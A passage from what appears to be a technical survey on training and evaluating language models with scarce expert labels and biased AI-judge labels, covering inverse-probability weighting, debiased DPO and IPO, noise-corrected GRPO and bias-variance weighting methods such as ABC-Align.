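The type of label matters as well as which item is labeled. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) is about how to divide a limited budget between direct labels and preferences over AI-generated outputs. Suppose experts can either grade one plan from each of two templates or say which plan is better, and they prefer the plan they would have graded higher. If grades are normally distributed and the templates are similar in quality, one comparison gives about 64% ($2/\pi$) as much information about the difference between the templates as the two grades. Comparisons are therefore the better purchase for choosing between the templates if each costs less than about 1.27 times as much as a grade, but they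 don't show whether either template is good.

### Confident errors and selective labels

People often assume that gold labels should go to the items the proxy is least sure about. This works if the proxy is reliable whenever it is confident, but an AI judge can be confidently wrong. Suppose the laboratory wants to know what share of 1,000 plans the experts would pass. The judge gives 800 of them a 90% chance of passing and the other 200 a 50% chance:

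| Judge's view | Plans | Judge's estimate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 90% | 80% |
| Unsure | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 74% |

If all 100 expert grades go to random plans from the unsure group, the judge will look correct on average, and the laboratory will keep the estimate of 82%. Giving 80 grades to the unsure group and 20 to the confident one isn't enough by itself, because the average correction is then only $0.2 \times (-10) = -2$ percentage points, which gives 80%. The grades are accurate, but too few come from the confident group, where the judge is wrong.

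*Inverse-probability weighting*, which PP-Rank uses for pairs of models, fixes this by dividing each correction by the probability $\pi_i$ that the laboratory selected that item. For $M$ items with proxy scores $S_i$ and gold labels $G_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}S_i+\frac1M\sum_{\text{labeled } i}\frac{G_i-S_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each confident plan had a 2.5% chance of selection, so its grade is weighted by 40. Each unsure plan had a 40% chance, so its grade is weighted by 2.5. The expected correction is $20 \times 40 \times (-0.10)/1000$, or −8 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 74%. If the confident plans had no chance of selection, no weight could correct the estimate.

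Weighting removes the bias, but the weighted estimate has a standard error of 7.2 percentage points because it depends so heavily on 20 grades. A random sample of 100 plans would have a standard error of only 4.2 points. The best split is 76 confident plans and 24 unsure ones, which is hardly different from a random sample.

Choosing items the judge is unsure about for gold grading helps when the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. If the judge gave the 800 confident plans a 99% chance of passing and 99% of them passed, the best split of 100 grades would be 44 confident plans and 56 unsure ones. The standard error would be 1.8 points instead of 2.4, and a random sample would need about 180 grades to match it. In general, an item's chance of selection should be proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on items like it. The laboratory has to estimate that error from gold labels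 or better models, since the judge's own confidence may be misleading. Selecting samples did not help in Ye and Benton's experiments.

The selection rules of Ding and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues always take the highest-scoring items, so no other item can be selected. This is reasonable if the only aim is to replace bad labels, but the laboratory can't use the resulting gold labels to estimate the judge's average error or to correct the judge on unselected items. To allow these uses, the laboratory can give every item some chance of selection and record that probability when it makes the choice. A simpler way is to spend part of the budget on a random sample, which leaves less for targeted labels but can reveal errors that the selection rule was not designed to find.

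## Training language models on AI preferences corrected by human labels

After buying its expert comparisons, the laboratory has to train on them together with many more AI labels. A widely used method for training on preference comparisons is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without first fitting a reward model.

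### Direct preference optimization

DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, in which $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues show that the policy with the highest value of this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

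$$r(x,y)=\tau\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\ln Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference between the rewards is therefore

$$m=\tau\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right].$$

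The preference formula used to fit reward models gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ as $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The policy's probabilities thus imply a prediction of which answer the person will choose. The DPO loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the chosen answer.

Suppose an expert prefers a concise plan to a padded one, and $\tau=0.5$. Before training, the policy equals the starting policy, so $m=0$, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the concise plan and halves that of the padded one, $m=0.5\times(\ln 2+\ln 2)=0.69$, the predicted probability rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. With the opposite label, the same change would have raised the loss to 1.10.

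Over many such comparisons, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share $q$ of labels that favor the concise plan. Training therefore multiplies the odds of writing a concise plan instead of a padded one by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

### Mixing human and AI labels

Suppose every comparison is between a concise plan and a padded one. The experts prefer the concise plan 70% of the time, but the judge favors long answers and prefers the concise plan only 40% of the time. If the starting policy writes both styles equally often, DPO on the expert labels would raise the share of concise plans to 84%, while DPO on the judge's labels would lower it to 31%.

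The laboratory has 10,000 comparisons with AI labels and 1,000 with human labels. If it pools them, $4{,}000+700$ of the 11,000 labels favor the concise plan, or 43%. The trained policy then writes concise plans 36% of the time, so the human labels barely change the result. Adding more AI labels would bring the policy closer to the judge's preference. The human labels would have to make up a third of the data before training no longer favored padding, and even then the policy would be far from what the experts want.

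### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose debiased DPO (DDPO), which uses the human labels to estimate the judge's effect on the loss and subtracts it. The judge labels the $n$ human-labeled comparisons as well, so the laboratory can compute the loss on each of them with both labels. Writing $\ell_i(\text{AI})$ and $\ell_i(\text{human})$ for the two losses, the corrected loss is

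$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\text{AI})-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI})-\ell_i(\text{human})\big].$$

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the weights $w_i$ are 1 and the method is prediction-powered inference with $\lambda=1$, applied to the loss instead of an average grade.

In the example, suppose the experts prefer the concise plan in 690 of the 1,000 paired comparisons and the judge prefers it in 385. In the other 10,000 comparisons, the judge prefers it 40% of the time. The corrected loss is the same as if the concise plan were preferred in $40-38.5+69=70.5\%$ of comparisons, so the trained policy writes concise plans 85% of the time, close to the 84% that unlimited expert labels would give.

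The correction is zero where the judge and the expert agree. Where they disagree, the difference between the two losses is $m$ or $-m$, which is linear and has no minimum. A flexible model could therefore lower the corrected loss without limit by memorizing the disagreements and making $m$ ever more extreme on them. The theory avoids this by assuming bounded rewards and a limited class of policies. In practice, the laboratory would need to watch the loss on held-out human labels and stop training before the model overfits.

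Xia and colleagues prove that the reward lost by the DDPO policy, compared with the best policy, is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\tau\varepsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac vN}+\sqrt{\frac{\nu v}{n}}+\sqrt\nu\,\|\hat w-w\|\right].$$

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and humans disagree, and $\|\hat w-w\|$ is the error in the weights. With correct weights, the loss shrinks to zero as both datasets grow, even if the judge stays biased. In the second term, a disagreement rate of 10% makes each human label count as much as ten.

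The bound is of little use for estimating actual sample sizes, however, because it requires the starting policy to give every answer a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, and a language model can write so many different answers that $\varepsilon$ must be extremely small. The bound also doesn't prove that the AI labels help. At the start of training, a human label pushes $m$ up or down with strength ½, while the correction pushes it with strength 1 when the human and AI labels disagree and 0 otherwise. The mean squares of these pushes are ¼ and the disagreement rate $\nu$, so the correction is likely to be noisier than the human labels alone once $\nu$ exceeds about 25%. A smaller $\lambda$ would reduce the noise, as it does in PPI++.

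### Weights for answers from different models

Human comparisons often come from an older dataset whose answers another model wrote. The judge's errors on those answers may differ from its errors on the current policy's answers. DDPO therefore uses *density-ratio weighting*, which weights each human-labeled comparison by how much more likely the current data source was to produce its two answers:

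$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the AI-labeled answers, and $\pi_{\text{H}}$ is the model that wrote the human-labeled ones.

Suppose 80% of the AI-labeled plans are padded, but only 20% of the human-labeled ones are. A pair of padded plans then has a weight of $4\times4=16$, a pair of concise plans has a weight of 1/16, and a pair with one of each has a weight of 1. Among 1,000 human comparisons, only about 40 would be between two padded plans, but they would carry 64% of the total weight. As with selective grading, weighting cannot make up for comparisons that nobody collected.

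The problem is much worse for whole answers. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so small differences compound. Suppose the two models' probabilities differ by about 10% on a typical token, independently and in either direction. With answers of 100 tokens, a weighted average of 1,000 comparisons would be about as noisy as an unweighted average of 135. With answers of 1,000 tokens, a few comparisons would get nearly all the weight, and even a weighted average of a million comparisons would be noisier than a single unweighted comparison.

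### Estimating the win rate directly

DPO assumes that differences in reward determine preferences, so it can't fit people who prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When labels are unanimous ($q=1$), the formula gives infinite odds for every $\tau$, and the penalty no longer keeps the policy near its starting point.

Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), does not make this assumption. It builds on Azar and colleagues' identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the policy's win rate minus the usual penalty. The win rate is the probability that a person prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

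At each step, DIPO generates new answers from both policies and averages the judge's estimated probability that the trained policy's answer is better. It then corrects this estimated win rate using the judge's weighted errors on human-labeled comparisons. For example, if the estimate is 62% and the weighted errors show that it is 9 points too high, the corrected win rate is 53%. Training then changes the policy to increase the corrected win rate.

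Each human-labeled comparison now has a weight of

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

and the method averages over both ways of assigning the two answers to the policies. Because the trained policy $\pi$ appears in the weight, the weights change during training and can become more extreme as the policy moves away from the answers people labeled. The algorithm clips them to a fixed range. If it cuts a weight of 40 to 10, that comparison contributes only a quarter of the correction it should, and some of the judge's bias returns. The theory assumes that no weight is ever large enough to need clipping.

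Xia and colleagues show that DIPO's estimate of the win rate can attain the *semiparametric efficiency bound*, the lowest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples when the form of human preferences is unknown. The Cramér–Rao bound is a similar limit for a model described by a few numbers. The semiparametric bound is the largest Cramér–Rao bound among all the smooth models of this kind that could describe the unknown preferences. When the estimate attains the semiparametric bound and AI labels are unlimited, the remaining noise comes from the unpredictable part of the human choices.

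The result requires the judge's preference probabilities to converge to the human ones, so it doesn't apply to a judge with a fixed bias. If the weights are correct, such a judge still doesn't bias DIPO's estimate for a given policy, but the estimate's variance is generally higher than the bound.

The regret here is the difference in win rate between the best policy and the one DIPO finds. Ignoring constants and a smaller sampling term, it is at most of order

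$$\tau+\sqrt{v\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)}+(\text{weight error})\times(\text{judge error}).$$

The two errors multiply, so a weight error of 0.2 and a judge error of 0.1 contribute only 0.02. If the laboratory knows exactly which model wrote the human-labeled answers, the weight error is zero and so is the product. This is the same double robustness as in the corrected average, although the theorem again assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero.

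DDPO's bound also multiplies the weight error by a measure of judge error, but that measure includes ordinary disagreement between people. Suppose people choose the concise plan 70% of the time, and the judge independently picks it with the same probability. Its labels will differ from theirs in 42% of comparisons, so $\sqrt\nu=0.65$. The judge error in DIPO's bound is zero, because the judge's probability matches theirs.

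### Experiments with language models

Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on writing positive film reviews, summarizing forum posts and answering single questions. They took a fully labeled dataset, flipped 40% of the labels at random to simulate an AI judge, and restored the correct labels for a random 20% of comparisons. The review task used 25,000 training reviews and a language model with 125 million parameters. The other tasks used Qwen2.5-1.5B.

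People supplied the correct labels only for summarization and dialogue, while GPT-4o-mini supplied them for the reviews. A more realistic dialogue test used Qwen3-30B in place of people and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the AI judge. The two models agreed on 62% of comparisons.

The table shows win rates against the starting model for the reviews and against the datasets' reference answers for the other tasks, with little randomness in generation:

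| Task | Starting model | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker model as judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, DDPO closed 77–92% of the distance between mixed and fully correct labels. With the weaker model as judge, it closed 60%.

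These comparisons leave out an important baseline, DPO trained only on the human-labeled 20%. At a disagreement rate of 40%, the correction's gradient at the start of training is at least 1.6 times as noisy as the gradient from the human labels alone, so discarding the AI labels might have worked as well or better. Random flips also make every preference look weaker while leaving the majority in favor of the better answer, so they don't resemble the errors of a judge that favors long answers. The human-labeled comparisons were a random part of the same dataset, so the correct density-ratio weights were all 1 and the DDPO experiments didn't test the weighting.

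DIPO's results were more modest. In all three of its main tasks, language models supplied the "human" labels. Qwen3-1.7B, which was the weak judge in the DDPO test, supplied them for summaries and dialogue. In the last row, gpt-oss-20b replaced the human labelers and Qwen3-30B was the judge, and the two agreed on 78% of comparisons. Sampled IPO is a simpler version that trains on a fixed set of answers without a correction.

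| Task | IPO, mixed labels | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79.9% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 96.4% |
| Summaries | 66.2% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Summaries, two models as labelers | 77.6% | 76.7% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 84.3% |

DIPO has the stronger guarantees, but for summaries it closed only 29% of the distance in the main test and did worse than uncorrected Sampled IPO. DIPO+ did better by adding a second estimate of the win rate that uses only human labels. The two estimates sum to twice the corrected average with $\lambda=½$, so part of the gain may come from a better weight on noisy AI labels. As written, DIPO+ also doubles the estimated win rate relative to the penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

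### Experiments with image models

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same corrected loss to diffusion models, which produce an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Its version of DPO measures how much better the trained model removes noise than the starting model does, and compares this improvement between the preferred image and the other one.

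For training, Pham and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of images, of which 1,250 had human labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can interpret images, labeled the rest. It agreed with people on about 80% of pairs in a separate check. The table gives scores from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer:

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
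| DPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 AI | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 AI | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| DPO, 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO performed about as well as DPO trained on four times as many human labels. The experiment also included a baseline missing from the DDPO tests, which was training on the human labels alone. DeDPO's corrected mixture of human and AI labels beat this baseline for both image models, though on a second dataset, HPDv2, its advantage was only 0.05 to 0.07.

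The accuracy of the AI labels can't fully explain the gain on SD1.5. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, no better than guessing, so its labels should have added nothing to the human ones. With CLIP as the judge, DeDPO scored 22.57 on SDXL, the same as with human labels alone. But on SD1.5 it scored 21.90, nearly as high as with Qwen. Perhaps the additional image pairs helped, or the effect of the corrected loss on training.

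With the number of human labels fixed at about 1,200, plain DPO's score on SD1.5 peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labeled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, while DeDPO's stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. DeDPO's correction kept the growing number of AI labels from outweighing the human ones, but adding more AI labels brought little further improvement.

Pham and colleagues also compared Qwen's labels with human labels randomly flipped at the same 20% error rate. Qwen's labels gave better results with both plain DPO (21.71 against 21.49) and DeDPO (21.91 against 21.72), so error rate alone is a poor measure of a judge. Qwen's labels may have done better because a judge makes more mistakes when two images are almost equally good, and those mistakes do little harm.

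### Correcting right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics and programming, training usually uses a verdict on each answer instead of a comparison between answers. A checker gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes checkers that reject correct answers in an unexpected format and tests that accept faulty programs.

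These are the flip rates from earlier: $e_0$ is the rate of false positives (wrong answers accepted) and $e_1$ the rate of false negatives (right answers rejected). If $r$ is the correct reward, the observed reward $\tilde r$ averages $e_0+(1-e_0-e_1)\,r$. Solving for $r$ gives a corrected reward that is right on average:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

With $e_0=0.2$ and $e_1=0.3$, the corrected reward is 1.6 for an accepted answer and −0.4 for a rejected one. A correct answer receives an average reward of $0.7\times1.6-0.3\times0.4=1$, and a wrong one receives $0.2\times1.6-0.8\times0.4=0$.

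This correction has no effect in *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method for these problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards, 1.6, 1.6, −0.4 and −0.4, give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean cancels $e_0$ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1-e_0-e_1$.

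The errors still weaken training because they increase the standard deviation. If half the answers are right, the average advantage of right answers is 2 higher than that of wrong ones with accurate rewards, but only 1 higher with the error rates in the example.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, deal with this in two ways. They apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, they estimate how much the correct rewards would vary within the group and divide by that instead.

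The variance estimate subtracts the variance due to checker errors, which can make it negative in small groups. With the same error rates and one accepted answer out of eight, the estimate is −0.11, and dividing by it would reverse the update. The October 2025 version of the algorithm also divides by the estimated variance, although the theory requires the standard deviation.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO reached 75.7% accuracy with artificial errors in the rewards, and the simple correction reached 75.4%. The variance estimate raised accuracy to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% achieved with accurate rewards.

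El Mansouri and colleagues then used real reward models as checkers for Dr. GRPO, with GSM8K for mathematics and the APPS problems for code:

| Policy | Task | Reward model | $e_0$ | $e_1$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
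| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains were 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. But these experiments used the same two error rates for every prompt, so the correction multiplied every advantage by the same number without changing which answers the training favored. Reducing the penalty for leaving the starting policy and increasing the step size would give the same update. The correction may therefore have helped because the penalty in the uncorrected runs was too strong for such weak rewards.

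An unexpected result with artificial errors also suggests that the training settings affected performance. With a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction but only 65.7% with perfectly accurate rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Unbiasedness can't explain the result, because an unbiased correction at best reproduces the accurate rewards on average. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a short test, restoring a common limit on update size that the experiments had left out raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

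Another correction needs only the false-negative rate, $e_1$. An accepted answer can get a reward of $e_1$ and a rejected one $-(1-e_1)$. Right answers then average zero and wrong ones average $-(1-e_0-e_1)$, where $e_0$ is the false-positive rate, so training still moves away from wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a correction that needs only $e_1$ with one that uses both rates. With artificial error rates of 10% and 20%, both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with accurate rewards, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

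### Estimating error rates from a gold sample

The laboratory can estimate the error rates by running the checker on answers with gold labels. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, $e_0=0.2$ and $e_1=0.3$, the standard error of the factor $1-e_0-e_1$ is 0.043, or 9% of its value. For the reward model used on code, the same sample would give a standard error of about 19%, because the factor is only 0.24. If the error rates are the same for every prompt and the estimated factor has the right sign, misestimating the factor changes the size of the update but not its direction.

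The gold sample also has to resemble the answers the policy writes. El Mansouri and colleagues used 20% of the dataset and created wrong answers by corrupting correct ones. A checker may reject these more often than the policy's own plausible mistakes, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

Error rates also vary with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% for the easiest. If false positives are negligible, the reward difference between right and wrong answers is about half as large on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A single correction scales both differences equally, so the hard problems still have too little influence. Estimating separate error rates for easy and hard prompts would fix this but requires enough gold labels in each group.

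If the judge's error rates vary between answers to the same prompt, the correction can leave a bias toward padding. In the earlier example, the false-positive rate was 20% for concise answers and 50% for padded ones. Correcting with the average rate of 35% and a false-negative rate of 10% gives wrong concise answers an average reward of −0.27 and wrong padded ones +0.27. The DDPO correction can handle this pattern because it uses the judge's error on each comparison instead of one average rate, but only if the human-labeled comparisons include enough padded answers.

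The error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If it also rejects more than 17% of the stronger model's right answers, $1-e_0-e_1$ is negative, and wrong answers earn higher rewards on average than right ones. A correction that still uses the old rates would not reverse this, so the laboratory needs new gold labels for the policy's current answers.

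## Accepting some bias to reduce variance

Corrected losses such as DDPO remove a judge's bias on average, but they must estimate that bias from a few gold labels, which makes training noisier. ABC-Align, the method of Frankel and colleagues, keeps some of the bias when this reduces the total error.

### Why unbiased gradients stay noisy

At each training step, the laboratory computes a *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The true gradient is an average over all possible examples, so the laboratory has to estimate it from a batch. Let $g_{\text{gold}}$ be the gradient on $n$ examples with gold labels, $g_{\text{pair}}$ the gradient on the same examples with the judge's labels, and $g_{\text{pool}}$ the gradient on $N$ further examples that have only the judge's labels.

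Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, combine the three in a method called PP-SSL:

$$g_{\text{gold}}+\lambda\,(g_{\text{pool}}-g_{\text{pair}}).$$

This is the corrected average from prediction-powered inference with gradients in place of grades, so it is unbiased for any $\lambda$ chosen in advance. This makes $\lambda$ easy to tune, because the expected squared length of the estimate equals the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance, and $\lambda$ affects only the variance. So after each step, PP-SSL adjusts $\lambda$ in the direction that would have made the estimate shorter. In experiments where the judge performed poorly on a subgroup of the data, PP-SSL did better than uncorrected training and corrections with a preset $\lambda$. *PPI-SVRG* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the same kind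 of correction with an older variance-reduction technique from optimization.

However, as with the average grade, no choice of $\lambda$ can remove all the noise. Let $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ be the variances of a single example's gradient with the gold label and with the judge's label, and $C$ their covariance, each summed over all parameters. Frankel and colleagues show that the best $\lambda$ leaves a variance of

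$$\frac Sn+\frac{C^2}{(n+N)\,\sigma_f^2},\qquad S=\sigma^2-\frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

More judge labels shrink the second term but not $S/n$, where $S$ is the part of the gold gradient's variance that the judge's gradient can't predict. $S$ is zero only if the two gradients are perfectly correlated.

Suppose $n=100$, $\sigma^2=\sigma_f^2=1$ and $C=0.8$. Then $S=0.36$, and with unlimited judge labels the variance is 0.0036, compared with 0.01 for the gold labels alone. This is the same gain as before, when 100 gold labels were worth 278. (The bound that Shoham and colleagues prove is too loose to show this gain. With these numbers it is 0.0114, which is higher than the variance without a judge.)

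### A gradient estimate with two weights

ABC-Align also varies the weight on the gold gradient:

$$a\,g_{\text{gold}}+b\,g_{\text{pool}}+(1-a-b)\,g_{\text{pair}}.$$

The two judge gradients have the same expected value, which differs from the true gradient by the judge's gradient bias. The weights add up to 1, so the estimate contains a share $1-a$ of that bias. Changing $b$ only moves weight between the two judge gradients, so it affects the variance but not the bias. Several familiar methods correspond to fixed choices of the weights:

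| Method | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 1 | 0 |
| Judge labels only | 0 | 1 |
| All labels pooled | $n/(n+N)$ | $N/(n+N)$ |
| DDPO with equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Doubly robust | 1 | $N/(n+N)$ |
| PP-SSL | 1 | $\lambda$ |

Writing $B$ for the length of the bias, the expected squared error is

$$(1-a)^2B^2+\frac{a^2\sigma^2+(1-a-b)^2\sigma_f^2+2a(1-a-b)C}{n}+\frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

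With unlimited judge labels the last term disappears. For a given $a$, the best $b$ is then $1-a+aC/\sigma_f^2$, which reduces the error to $(1-a)^2B^2+a^2S/n$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},\qquad \text{error}=a^*\,\frac Sn.$$

Suppose $B=0.03$ in the example. Then $a^*=0.0009/0.0045=0.2$ and the best $b$ is 0.96. The error is 0.00072, compared with 0.0009 for the judge alone, 0.0036 for the best unbiased estimate and 0.01 for gold alone. Most of the improvement comes from using a good judge, and the gold labels reduce the error by a further fifth.

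If $B=0.3$, the judge alone has an error of 0.09. The best weight on gold rises to 0.96 and the error is 0.0035, only 4% below that of the best unbiased estimate. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) proves a similar result for companies that run many experiments. If the company knows how biased an old experiment is, using it always reduces the error of a new estimate, although the reduction is tiny when the bias is large.

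### Estimating the bias from the same gold labels

In practice the laboratory doesn't know $B$. It can only compare the judge's gradient with the gold labels, and even with unlimited judge labels, its best estimate of the difference has variance $S/n$. In the example, the standard error is 0.06, twice the smaller bias. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, point out that when the two estimates are independent, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the original quantity, and explain that, for a single number, no combined estimate can beat the unbiased one at every level of bias.

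A simple approach is to put the estimated bias into the formula for $a^*$. If the gradient is a single, normally distributed number and the laboratory knows $S$, the expected squared errors are:

| Bias $B$ | Judge only | Best unbiased | Best weight, $B$ known | Weight from estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.0017 |
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0036 | 0.0031 | 0.0045 |
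| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.0040 |

At $B=0.03$, having to estimate the bias removes nearly half of the gain over the unbiased estimate. When the bias exceeds about 0.09, the laboratory would do better to use the unbiased estimate. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. Their biases can cancel, but Zhang and colleagues find that weights fitted to estimated biases also fit the noise in those estimates.

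A real gradient has a component for every parameter, which makes the total error easier to reduce. Charles Stein and Willard James showed that with three or more equally noisy, independent components, shrinking an unbiased estimate toward a fixed guess can reduce the total squared error no matter how bad the guess is. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (Rosenman et al., 2020) applies this idea to the effects of medical and other treatments, using one weight for all of them. ABC-Align likewise uses one pair of weights for the whole gradient.

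But reducing the total error can greatly increase the error in one component. Suppose the gradient has 100 components like the one in the example, and the judge is biased by 0.3 in only one of them, which controls padding. The unbiased estimate has a total error of $100\times0.0036=0.36$. The best $a$ is $0.09/0.45=0.2$, which reduces the total to 0.072. However, the estimate keeps 80% of the judge's bias in the padding component, where the squared error rises from 0.0036 to 0.058. The policy would therefore learn to pad, even though the gradient is more accurate overall.

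### Tuning the weights during training

ABC-Align adjusts $a$ and $b$ after every step, but unlike PP-SSL, it can't do this simply by looking for a shorter estimate. When $a$ is below 1, the estimate contains some of the judge's bias. If that bias points against the true gradient, adding more of it makes the estimate shorter but less accurate.

The method therefore subtracts $2(1-a)H$ from the squared length, where $H$ is the inner product of the true gradient and the bias. It estimates $H$ by splitting the gold batch in half and multiplying the gold gradient from one half by the judge's error on the other. The noise in the two factors is independent, so it cancels on average. AdaGrad, a standard optimization algorithm, then updates the two weights. Frankel and colleagues prove that over $T$ steps, the average squared error exceeds that of the best fixed pair of weights by at most a term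 of order $1/\sqrt T$.

The experiments depart from this theory in two ways. Estimates of $H$ from single batches are noisy, so Frankel and colleagues average them over many steps. This averaging breaks the unbiasedness that the proof assumes. In GRPO, the best weights also change as the policy generates new answers. There the method estimates $B$, $S$ and $C$ from each batch and puts them into the formulas. The same gold labels then determine both the weights and the gradient, so the error formula no longer holds exactly.

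### How bias and noise build up over many steps

The convergence guarantee concerns the true gradient, whose length is zero when training reaches a minimum (or another point where the loss is flat). Let $s$ be the step size as a fraction of the largest one the theorem allows. After $T$ steps, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most

$$\frac{h}{sT}+\text{average squared bias}+s\times\text{average variance},$$

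where $h$ depends on the starting loss and on how sharply the loss curves. Smaller steps reduce the effect of the variance but not that of the bias. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, find the same in general: with a persistent bias, training is only guaranteed to get close to a solution. Demidovich and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, prove a bound with the same pattern. PP-SSL has no such limit, because its bias is zero.

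ABC-Align's formula for $a^*$ minimizes squared bias plus variance. That sum is the right quantity to minimize only at the largest step size, $s=1$. With $B=0.03$ and $s=0.1$, the weight $a=0.2$ contributes 0.00059 to the bound, while the best unbiased estimate contributes 0.00036. In this example, the unbiased estimate has the better guarantee whenever $s$ is below one sixth.

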